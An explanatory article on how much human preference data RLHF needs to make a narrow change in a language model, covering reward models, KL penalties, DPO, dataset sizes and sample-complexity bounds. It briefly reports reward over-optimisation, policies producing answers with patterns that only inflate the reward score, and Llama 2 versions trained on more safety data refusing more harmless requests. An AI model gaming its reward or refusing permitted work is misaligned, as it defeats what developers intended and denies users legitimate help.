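# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback needs so much data to make small changes in large language models

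## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback change a model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model to score answers, then train the language model further so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. Companies use RLHF to make chat assistants follow instructions and produce less harmful text.

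RLHF comes late in a model's training. In the first stage, pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Meta's Llama 3 was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it is an unreliable assistant. The next stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. RLHF starts from the fine-tuned model.

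Good example answers are slow and expensive for developers to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to capture in a single correct answer. Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives this as a core intuition for why the method works so well.

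Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set up the pipeline at OpenAI for two modest tasks, continuing stories in a given style and summarising articles. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, applied it to GPT-3 across the whole range of customer requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, producing InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Human choices are still part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve the company's models.

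### From choices to scores

A language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt yields different answers on different tries. The developer samples two of these answers and shows them to a labeler, a person paid to judge them, who picks the better one. Each choice is called a comparison, or label.

Labelers choose between answers instead of scoring each one because, in early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into pairs, so one ranking of nine answers produced up to 36 comparisons. Some labeling screens let people say how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that developers have still reduced this to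 a plain win or loss before training the reward model. The preferred answer only has to be better than the one it is compared with, so it may still be poor.

The reward model turns these wins and losses into scores. It is usually a language model itself, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

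P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The reward gap is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. This means A should win about 73 out of 100 such choices. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the gap. If the gap is zero, both answers are equally likely to win.

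Training works in the opposite direction, starting from people's choices and finding scores that make those choices probable. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. An optimiser adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. The finished reward model can then score answers that no person has read, which is its purpose. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, presents it as a way to reduce the human input that reinforcement learning would otherwise need.

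### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage, the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Lambert describes the training loop in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the same textbook. The policy receives a prompt and generates one complete answer, called a rollout, which the reward model scores. A frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable the same text was before training, and this is used to calculate a penalty explained below. The score and the penalty determine how the policy is changed. The loop then repeats with new prompts, and training may run for thousands or millions of batches.

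The change itself follows the policy gradient, which in its simplest form is one line:

change in parameters ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x)

π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more probable. Ψ measures how good the answer was, usually relative to the average. The update makes the answer more probable if Ψ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Training does not show the policy a correct answer at this stage, so the policy has to produce a better answer by chance before training can reinforce it.

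The steps must also be small because each one is based on a noisy estimate from a limited batch of rollouts. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a large update based on such an estimate can destroy the model. To prevent this, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, limits how far each update can move the policy.

PPO limits each step, but many small steps in the same direction can still carry the policy a long way. The KL penalty restrains the total movement. Developers do not train the policy for score alone. They maximise the average, over prompts and rollouts, of

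r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets how heavily drift counts. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero if nothing has changed. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. Take an answer of 100 tokens and suppose that training has made each token 10% more probable than it was. The logarithm comes to about 9.5, so the penalty takes roughly 0.19 off that answer's score.

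In the story-continuation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged only the style of the text, while the penalty encouraged the policy to stay coherent and on topic. The penalty also keeps the policy near the kind of answer the reward model was trained on, a purpose that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) states as well. This matters because the reward model's scores are unreliable for answers far from those in its training data.

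Over-optimisation is training so hard against an imperfect reward model that the scores it gives rise while the true quality of the answers falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, which made true quality measurable. The effect appeared both under reinforcement learning and under the simpler method of sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Every reward model is somewhat imperfect because it comes from a limited number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much drift a given number of comparisons can support, and concluded that the KL allowance should grow only with the logarithm of that number. They tested the underlying law with up to 300,000 comparisons and it fitted well, though the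 judge was a 70-billion-parameter model rather than a crowd of people.

The stages can run more than once. Developers can collect all the comparisons before training the policy (offline RLHF), or keep collecting them in rounds, using outputs from the policy as it changes (online RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says that production systems rarely rely on a single pass.

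### Doing without the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the objective above: for any reward function, the best possible policy has an exact formula. It takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

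r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Two answers to the same prompt share that last term, so it cancels out of the reward gap. The remaining terms go into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the policy's own probabilities replacing the scores. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Doing without a separate reward model and without sampling answers during training saves a good deal of computing and engineering. However, the method uses the same set of comparisons, and nothing in the derivation reduces the number that people must supply. Liu and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model can be the better choice when the main concern is getting the most out of each comparison.

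### Three things called "data"

It is easy to get confused about how much data RLHF needs, because the word covers three things with very different prices.

Comparisons are human choices between answers, so someone has to be paid to read the answers. Prompts are the questions and requests that the model answers. Developers can take them from user logs, and in the reinforcement learning stage they include no human judgements. Rollouts are the answers that the policy generates during training. They take computing time but need no human labels, because the reward model scores them.

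In its reinforcement learning stage, InstructGPT generated 256,000 rollouts from about 31,000 unlabeled prompts, or about eight per prompt. The story experiments of Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human judgements, each a pick of the best of four continuations, and 2 million rollouts, or 400 per judgement. A complaint that RLHF needs a lot of data may therefore be about the wages paid for human judgements or the computing needed for rollouts, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

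### A small correction

Training InstructGPT was a broad change that turned a text predictor into an assistant. Much of the later work on a model is narrower. A small correction changes one narrow behaviour of a trained model and should leave everything else as it was.

Suppose an assistant answers questions well but too often ends with an unrequested offer of further help. When a user asks how long to boil an egg, for example, it gives the time and then offers breakfast recipes. The developer wants fewer of these offers without changing anything else, including the assistant's facts, tone and willingness to suggest a next step to a user who needs one.

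An employee would need to hear the instruction "Do not end with an offer of further help unless the user needs one" only once. The standard pipeline has no way to pass that sentence directly to the model. The sentence can go into the instructions for labelers, and such instructions do contain rules of this sort. Those that Ouyang and colleagues wrote for their final evaluations counted it as helpful not to ramble or to repeat information from the question. But the reward model receives only the labelers' choice of answer, not the rule they followed.

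Suppose a labeler compares two answers to the egg question. The first gives only the cooking times for a soft and a hard yolk. The second gives a single time, mentions cold water, and ends by offering recipes. The labeler follows the new rule and picks the first. The record contains the prompt, both answers and the labeler's choice. But the first answer was also shorter, gave two cooking times instead of one, and left out the cold water. The labeler chose it because of the offer in the second answer, but the record would be the same if the reason had been any of the other differences.

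Written feedback could explain why one answer is better than another. Lambert mentions that it gives a richer signal but is more complicated to collect, and that developers have explored it less. In the standard method, a developer who knows exactly what to change can convey it only through choices between whole answers, and developers have collected thousands of these choices for real training runs.

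## How many human comparisons have real training runs used?

Published runs have used between a few hundred and well over a million human comparisons. The smallest counts come from projects with one narrow goal, and the largest from attempts to improve a model at almost everything it does. RLHF therefore doesn't always need as much data as its reputation suggests.

### From a backflip to a chat assistant

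Some of the best-known early results came from simulated robots and game-playing programs rather than language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained these systems by having people compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. On standard robot-movement tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. On Qbert, the program never learned to beat the first level. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

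Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models two years later. They found that 5,000 human judgements were enough to make story continuations happier or more vividly descriptive. Labelers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using four times as many judgements brought no measurable improvement. When labelers compared the two directly, they preferred the 5,000-judgement model to the 20,000-judgement model 48% of the time on one style and 47% on the other.

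The same team collected up to 60,000 judgements for summarising, which was harder, and the extra judgements didn't help consistently. The model trained on 60,000 beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts, but 62% of the time on news articles. The researchers suspected that noise caused the inconsistency. The 60,000-judgement models also mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate and quick to check. Another 60,000 judgements under the same instructions would presumably have rewarded copying just as much.

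For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers supervised their labelers more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, or minutes each, whereas comparisons of the video clips had taken seconds.

InstructGPT's total depends on whether one counts prompts or pairs of answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking splits into 6 to 36 pairs, so the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning peculiarities of its training examples that did not carry over to new ones. The number of prompts is probably the better guide to how many independent judgements people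 made.

Anthropic and Meta then collected comparisons for general assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant built from three successive collections, the last gathered from models retrained roughly every week. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) lists 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness in data gathered with one 52-billion-parameter model, apparently the first collection. If so, nearly all the later growth was in helpfulness comparisons.

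According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons drawn from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on comparisons made by paid labelers. It dropped any comparison in which the labeler expressed only the weakest level of preference, so labelers made more comparisons than the reward models used.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. The model's answers changed with each round of training, so part of this work was gathering new comparisons before the next round to keep the reward model accurate.

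### What developers use now

Lambert describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and reports that as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human-labeled sets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers a range of tasks and languages.

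Cost is one reason for the scarcity. Lambert puts the price of a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Such a contract might run for six weeks, and teams expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones because of poor quality. Many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human labels. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what share of the judgements used to train their latest models came from humans rather than AI.

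*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that the leading reward models on RewardBench were trained on between 10,000 and more than 700,000 preference examples. RewardBench is a standard test of whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Not all of the training examples were labeled by humans, because some popular datasets, such as UltraFeedback, contain rankings generated by a model.

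### What extra comparisons bought

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Guessing would get 50%. For summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported that accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. The three doublings in that range added a little over three points, and the last one required 32,000 additional comparisons. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern for their assistant, where accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

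*Llama 2* reported that reward-model accuracy had not yet levelled off as Meta collected more comparisons week by week. Shen, Sharma and Qin cite this as continued improvement at 2.9 million examples, but that number overstates the evidence because it includes public datasets, among them more than a million comparisons from StackExchange. Meta measured the trend on the data it collected itself.

The two findings are compatible. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the number of comparisons doubles, it keeps rising, but each new comparison adds less than the one before. At the rate found for summaries, going from 65,000 comparisons to 1.4 million would raise accuracy by about five points.

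Average accuracy is a poor guide for a small correction. Suppose the unrequested offer of help determines which response is preferred in one comparison in 200. If a reward model goes from guessing on those pairs to getting every one right, its overall accuracy rises by only a quarter of a percentage point. A developer watching the average could miss that the correction had fully worked, or could see a full point of improvement that had nothing to do with the offers.

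### When more data did not help

Shen, Sharma and Qin compared four public datasets by training reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on different amounts of each. More data gave small gains on unseen comparisons from the same dataset, but it often didn't improve the RewardBench score and sometimes lowered it.

The researchers found that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data, on RewardBench. They do not name the category, but it cannot have been every category, because HH-RLHF led on reasoning at all sample sizes. SafeRLHF led on safety, so the smaller dataset probably won where its subject matched the test.

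HH-RLHF also seems to contain a lot of repetition. Depending on the model, 10% to 25% of it was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy that the whole dataset gave, while SafeRLHF took at least half. (This is a lenient test, since a reward model that only guesses already gets most of the way to 95%.)

These results are mildly encouraging for small corrections. A developer who wants fewer closing offers knows which comparisons are relevant, and a modest number of those may be more effective than a huge general collection.

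Adding prompts can also fail to improve a model. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added five million new prompts to an original set of one million. The new prompts were for the reinforcement learning stage, so adding them did not require new human comparisons. The overall test score was 37.7 both with and without the new prompts.

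The reward model rated the policy's answers above the reference answers on about 90% of the new prompts. When people read these high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that only inflated the score, which is the over-optimisation described earlier.

To fix this, the team kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where the policy had found less to exploit, and trained on mathematics and coding first. The overall score rose to 38.8. Performance fell when they kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead. The obstacle here was the quality of the scoring and the prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether more human comparisons would have helped.

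### How close these runs come to a small correction

Most of these counts are indirect evidence of how many comparisons a small correction needs, because none of the projects was meant to remove one habit from a finished assistant, and few published runs isolate a change of that kind. The most relevant counts come from the style experiments and a safety experiment at Meta.

Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 judgements for a change of style, which seems a natural first estimate of how many a small change needs. Their labelers judged only one quality. The researchers also point to earlier work in which pre-trained models learned to recognise sentiment from very few labeled examples. The reward model may already have been able to detect the relevant qualities and needed to learn little more than which ones people wanted.

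But the resulting change was sweeping. In one of their examples, some characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. After training for happiness, an officer smiles in all three of the continuations shown. That suited the experiment, because labelers were supposed to reward happy text everywhere. A small correction should apply only in some cases, so some of the comparisons have to show where it shouldn't apply. The style experiments didn't need comparisons of that kind.

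Meta's experiment came closer to adding one kind of behaviour to a broad training set. *Llama 2* describes six versions of the model, each trained on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples and a different share of roughly 100,000 safety samples, from none to all. Safety scores improved greatly as the share grew, and the average helpfulness score stayed level. The versions with more safety data also refused more harmless requests, but such refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data.

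The change in this experiment was still much larger than a small correction. Safety covered topics from terrorism to unqualified medical advice, and Meta trained each version from the pre-trained model rather than correcting a finished assistant. Meta also scored the results with its own reward models. The experiment shows that a developer can add about a tenth more data on one theme without lowering average helpfulness, but it doesn't show how few samples are needed to change a single habit.

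A large total can also include few comparisons that bear on a particular distinction. Meta recorded whether each answer in its safety comparisons was safe. In only 18% of the comparisons did the labeler prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. Those pairs did not directly contrast safe with unsafe, though they could still teach the reward model which of two safe answers was better or which of two unsafe ones was less bad.

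The same would happen with closing offers if a developer sampled pairs at random. Suppose the assistant adds an unrequested offer to 20% of its answers, independently each time. Then 64% of pairs would contain no offer, 4% would contain two, and only 32% would compare an answer with an offer to one without. The developer would need more than 15,000 random pairs to get 5,000 of these comparisons.

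## Why does one comparison say so little about a small change?

People who dislike unrequested offers of help can still pick an answer that ends with one, because they compare whole answers and have many other reasons to prefer one. The offer may change only a few choices in a hundred. A single choice is therefore almost no evidence of whether people like the offer, and a developer has to collect many choices to distinguish a preference from chance.

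### How much one choice can reveal

Take two answers that differ only in the closing offer, and suppose the developer has no idea which version people like better. There are two possibilities, so settling the question takes one bit of information. If people pick the version they like better with probability p, one choice supplies at most

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

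The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the choice is. It is zero when people always pick the same version, so a single choice shows which one they prefer. It rises to one bit when they pick each version half the time, and a choice then reveals nothing.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the reward gap, written d here, into p. For a small gap, p is about 1/2 + d/4. Entropy is almost flat near an even split, so a small departure from 1/2 lowers it only by about 2.9 times the square of that departure. Putting the two together gives

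1 − H(p) ≈ 0.18 d²

Halving the gap leaves a quarter of the information, so the developer needs four times as many comparisons. The number needed grows as 1/d².

Counting votes leads to the same rule. In n comparisons, the better-liked version should get about nd/4 votes more than half, while chance typically moves the count by about √n/2. The expected excess is larger than this typical variation only when n is above 4/d². A common, stricter statistical standard is that a test should wrongly find a preference only 5% of the time when there is none, and detect a real one 80% of the time. Meeting it takes about 31/d² comparisons when the gap is small.

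| Reward gap | Better-liked version wins | Bits per choice | Comparisons needed | If 32% of pairs show the difference | If 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 11 | 34 | 550 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 34 | 110 | 1,700 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.044 | 130 | 400 | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.007 | 790 | 2,500 | 39,000 |

(These counts use the usual normal approximation. An exact calculation for a gap of 2 gives 12 instead of 11.)

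The last two columns allow for pairs in which the behaviour does not differ. If an assistant adds the offer to 20% of its answers, as in the earlier example, 32% of random pairs will contain one answer with the offer and one without. If the habit appeared in only 1% of answers, about 2% of pairs would differ, and the developer would pay people to read about fifty pairs for every useful one. Rare habits are expensive to correct this way, even if people feel strongly about them. Developers can avoid much of this waste by deliberately building pairs that differ in the behaviour, as a later section explains.

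Even the figure of 39,000 is optimistic, because it assumes that the developer already knows to sort the pairs by whether they contain an offer, that the two answers are otherwise equally good, and that labelers notice the offer.

### When labelers disagree or do not notice

Labelers often disagree even when they compare whole answers, which can differ in any respect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to compare answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Wu also cites a figure reported for the dataset itself, in which researchers and labelers agreed 63% of the time.

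These percentages can be converted into gaps like those in the table. If every pair had the same gap and people chose independently, 63% agreement would correspond to a gap of about 1.1, and 56% to about 0.7. The conversion is rough because real gaps vary from pair to pair. But if two complete answers are typically about 1 apart, 0.2 is a reasonable guess for one superfluous sentence, and at that gap two labelers would agree 50.5% of the time.

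The same participants also paid little attention to what they had chosen. On some trials, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the answer they had rejected as their pick. They failed to report the switch in 91% of 200 such trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. This suggests that many of the choices rested on weak preferences, though it does not show that the original labels were wrong, because the switch came after the choice.

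People also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases where one person rated two similar prompts at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, one of the rating datasets it examined, the median labeler did this on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts. In another, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may have been justified, since the prompts were not identical.

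If the inconsistency is pure chance and flips a fraction f of the labels, the winning margin of the better-liked version, p − 1/2, is multiplied by 1 − 2f. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that a version of DPO designed for noisy labels has an error bound that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f), so reaching the same bound takes 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the 790 comparisons in the table become about 2,200, and with 30% flipped they become about 4,900.

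*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement can reflect ambiguous wording or differing values rather than mistakes. Suppose 55% of users always dislike closing offers and 45% always like them. Their comparisons will look just like those from a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent, with a gap of 0.2. More comparisons would measure the 55% more precisely but would not reveal which users want the offers.

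A lopsided preference can also go unseen because people don't notice the relevant detail. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, builds this into the Bradley–Terry formula by replacing the reward gap with

b + a · d

where d is the gap a labeler would perceive after careful thought, a is the attention the labeler gives to the difference, and b is any bias unrelated to merit, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left. With no bias and full attention (a = 1), this is the ordinary formula. With half the attention, a gap of 0.2 acts like a gap of 0.1, and the 790 comparisons become about 3,100.

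Xing proved that no way of analysing the labels gets around this. Assume there is no bias and the level of attention is known. To tell a gap of +d from a gap of −d with at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 3.24/(a²d²) comparisons. For a gap of 0.2 and full attention, that is 81. A simple majority vote would need about 270. (The 790 in the table is higher still because that test also has to rule out the possibility that people have no preference.)

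An even split between two answers can therefore mean that the answers are equally good or that people missed the difference between them. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". No number of ordinary comparisons can tell the two cases apart without outside information about attention.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Labelers prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B above A because B beats C so often.

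Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models. No single set of scores could fit 4.2% of the voting pattern, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance. The excess was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. It doesn't prove that attention was the cause, since pooling votes from different people and prompts can produce the same pattern.

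Label errors seem especially damaging on close pairs. Wu trained reward models after reversing the labels on 30% of pairs. Reversing the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Reversal is harsher than inattentive labeling, because a labeler who guesses still gets about half of the pairs right. The usual accuracy check was also a poor way to detect errors, since reversing a random 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

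### A choice without its reason

So far the two answers have differed only in the closing offer, but real pairs differ in hundreds of ways. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) measured how many token insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one answer into the other. When the same small Llama 2 model wrote both answers to a prompt, the average was 427, of which a closing offer might account for 15.

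The other differences between the answers make the effect of the offer harder to see, even when they are unrelated to it. Suppose that leaving out the offer is worth 0.2, and that everything else about the answers adds a gap of 2, which favours each answer equally often. The answer without the offer then wins 90% of the time when the other differences favour it and 14% of the time when they favour the other answer. The average is 52.1%, compared with 55% when all else was equal. A developer who simply counted votes would need about 4,400 useful comparisons instead of 790.

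A reward model can do better than counting votes because it can learn to predict the effect of the other differences. If it did so perfectly, about 1,900 comparisons would be enough in this example. That is still more than 790 because the other differences nearly decide many of the choices, leaving the offer little chance to change them.

The developer needs even more comparisons if the offer tends to come with something else, such as the extra length in the egg example. When the answer with the offer is also the longer one, a preference for the other answer doesn't show whether people dislike the offer or the length. By a standard result from regression, if the correlation between the difference in offers and the difference in length is ρ, the developer needs about 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many comparisons. A correlation of 0.7 nearly doubles the number, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it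 by more than five. If every answer with an offer were longer by exactly the same amount, no number of comparisons would be enough to separate the two effects.

Huang and Goyal scored each pair of answers by dividing a measure of the wanted difference between them by a measure of their total difference. The wanted difference was the gap between the rewards a reward model gave the two answers. The total difference combined the number of token edits between the answers with the gap between the probabilities the starting model gave them. Huang and Goyal then trained small models with DPO on datasets with different average scores. Datasets with higher average scores tended to produce larger improvements on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat ability. The correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone.

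The datasets differed in other ways too, so the correlation is only suggestive. The labels also came from a reward model or a fixed rule, not from people. One rule was to always prefer the answer from the stronger of two models. After training on the resulting dataset, one model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 15% to 8%. Consistent differences in style between the two sources, such as the use of emojis, showed up in the trained models' answers. A later section discusses this kind of unintended effect.

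### Similar answers produce weak updates

Comparing two answers that differ only in the closing offer can avoid the confusion. But *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models trained in the standard way learn slowly from such pairs.

The cause lies in the reward model's representation of each answer, the long list of numbers from which its final layer computes the score. When the reward model learns from a comparison, the size of the change to the final layer is

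(1 − p) × (distance between the two representations)

where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. The first factor is useful, since it makes the update larger if the prediction was worse. The second has nothing to do with whether the prediction was right. Two nearly identical answers usually have nearly identical representations, so the update is small even if the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derived an upper limit with the same form.

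They checked this on RewardBench. Among pairs with similar prediction errors, updates were larger when the two responses' representations were further apart. Updates were smallest on average in the reasoning category, where a pair may consist of a correct program and a copy with one mistake. The representations in safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, were much further apart. In a mixed batch, pairs with large differences can outweigh the ones that isolate a small behaviour.

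One remedy, NormBT, weights each pair in inverse proportion to the distance between the representations of its two answers. It was tested on two reward models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, trained on 80,000 pairs from a broad collection. NormBT raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7% for the smaller model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for the larger. The gains were concentrated in pairs with the most similar answers, and accuracy fell slightly in a few other categories.

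Weak updates differ from the other problems because a small change to the training formula, NormBT, gave better results with the same labels. They leave some of the information in a comparison unused, but they do not reduce how much the comparison contains. NormBT therefore cannot help if labelers missed the difference.

### What the theorems add

The 1/d² rule applies to one question about one behaviour, but a reward model has to learn many things at once. Theorists have asked how many comparisons that takes.

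The best-known result is by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the prompt and answer, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the weights are unknown. With high probability, the typical error in the reward gaps estimated from n comparisons is then at most

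a constant × √( k / (γ² n) )

leaving out a small term for the chance that the bound fails. The number γ depends on how large rewards can get. Cutting the error in half takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes twice as many. To learn about a gap of 0.2, the error has to be well below 0.2, so the 1/d² rule reappears, now multiplied by the number of features.

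The "typical error" is an average over the kinds of pairs in the dataset. Suppose only 2% of pairs compare a response that makes an offer with one that doesn't. A reward model that missed a gap of 0.2 on all of those pairs and was perfect on the rest would have a typical error of only 0.03. The bound therefore guarantees little about behaviours that the comparisons rarely cover.

Poor coverage can also lead to a worse policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers in which a policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward model has an average shortfall of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons are used to fit the model. Lowering the estimated reward of unfamiliar answers avoids the problem. They suggest that the KL penalty plays a similar role in practice.

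Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, dropped the assumption of a weighted sum. Their bound on a reward model's accuracy also has the square of the reward gap in the denominator. They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 items and known rewards. Spreading the rewards further apart without changing their order made the ranking easier to learn, especially when there were few comparisons. Choosing comparisons that linked the items together better also helped when the gaps were large enough, but made no difference when the gaps were too small.

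### Very large gaps cause a different problem

Small gaps in quality between two answers are hard to learn. When the gap is large, it is easy for the developer to learn which answer is better, but still hard to learn by how much.

The better answer wins 99.75% of the time at a reward gap of 6 and 99.97% of the time at a gap of 8. A developer needs thousands of comparisons to tell these cases apart, because they differ only in how often the worse answer wins, which is about once in 400 comparisons at a gap of 6 and once in 3,000 at a gap of 8. The bound of Zhu and colleagues accounts for this through γ, which shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows.

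When a policy is improving, two candidate answers may both beat a poor third answer almost every time. Comparing each with the poor answer then reveals very little about which candidate is better. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that, for this reason, all earlier guarantees for online RLHF required an amount of data that grew exponentially with the reward range.

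Their method pairs an answer from the current policy with one from a recent version of it, instead of the original model, and updates that version at intervals. Because this opponent keeps getting better, the comparisons stay informative. The method also encourages the policy to explore answers that might win. Chen and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons then grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially, though doubling the range still multiplies the bound by 128.

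In experiments where a reward model supplied the labels, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 36.1% for repeated rounds of DPO. The exponential problem matters little for a small correction, because the gap is small, unless the developer compares the corrected answers with much worse ones.

### Does the KL penalty make learning faster?

In many results, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/s², where s is how far the trained policy falls below the best possible value of its training objective. Some recent theorems look more hopeful. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a rate of 1/s for preference data when the objective includes a KL penalty. At that rate, cutting the shortfall to a tenth would take ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred.

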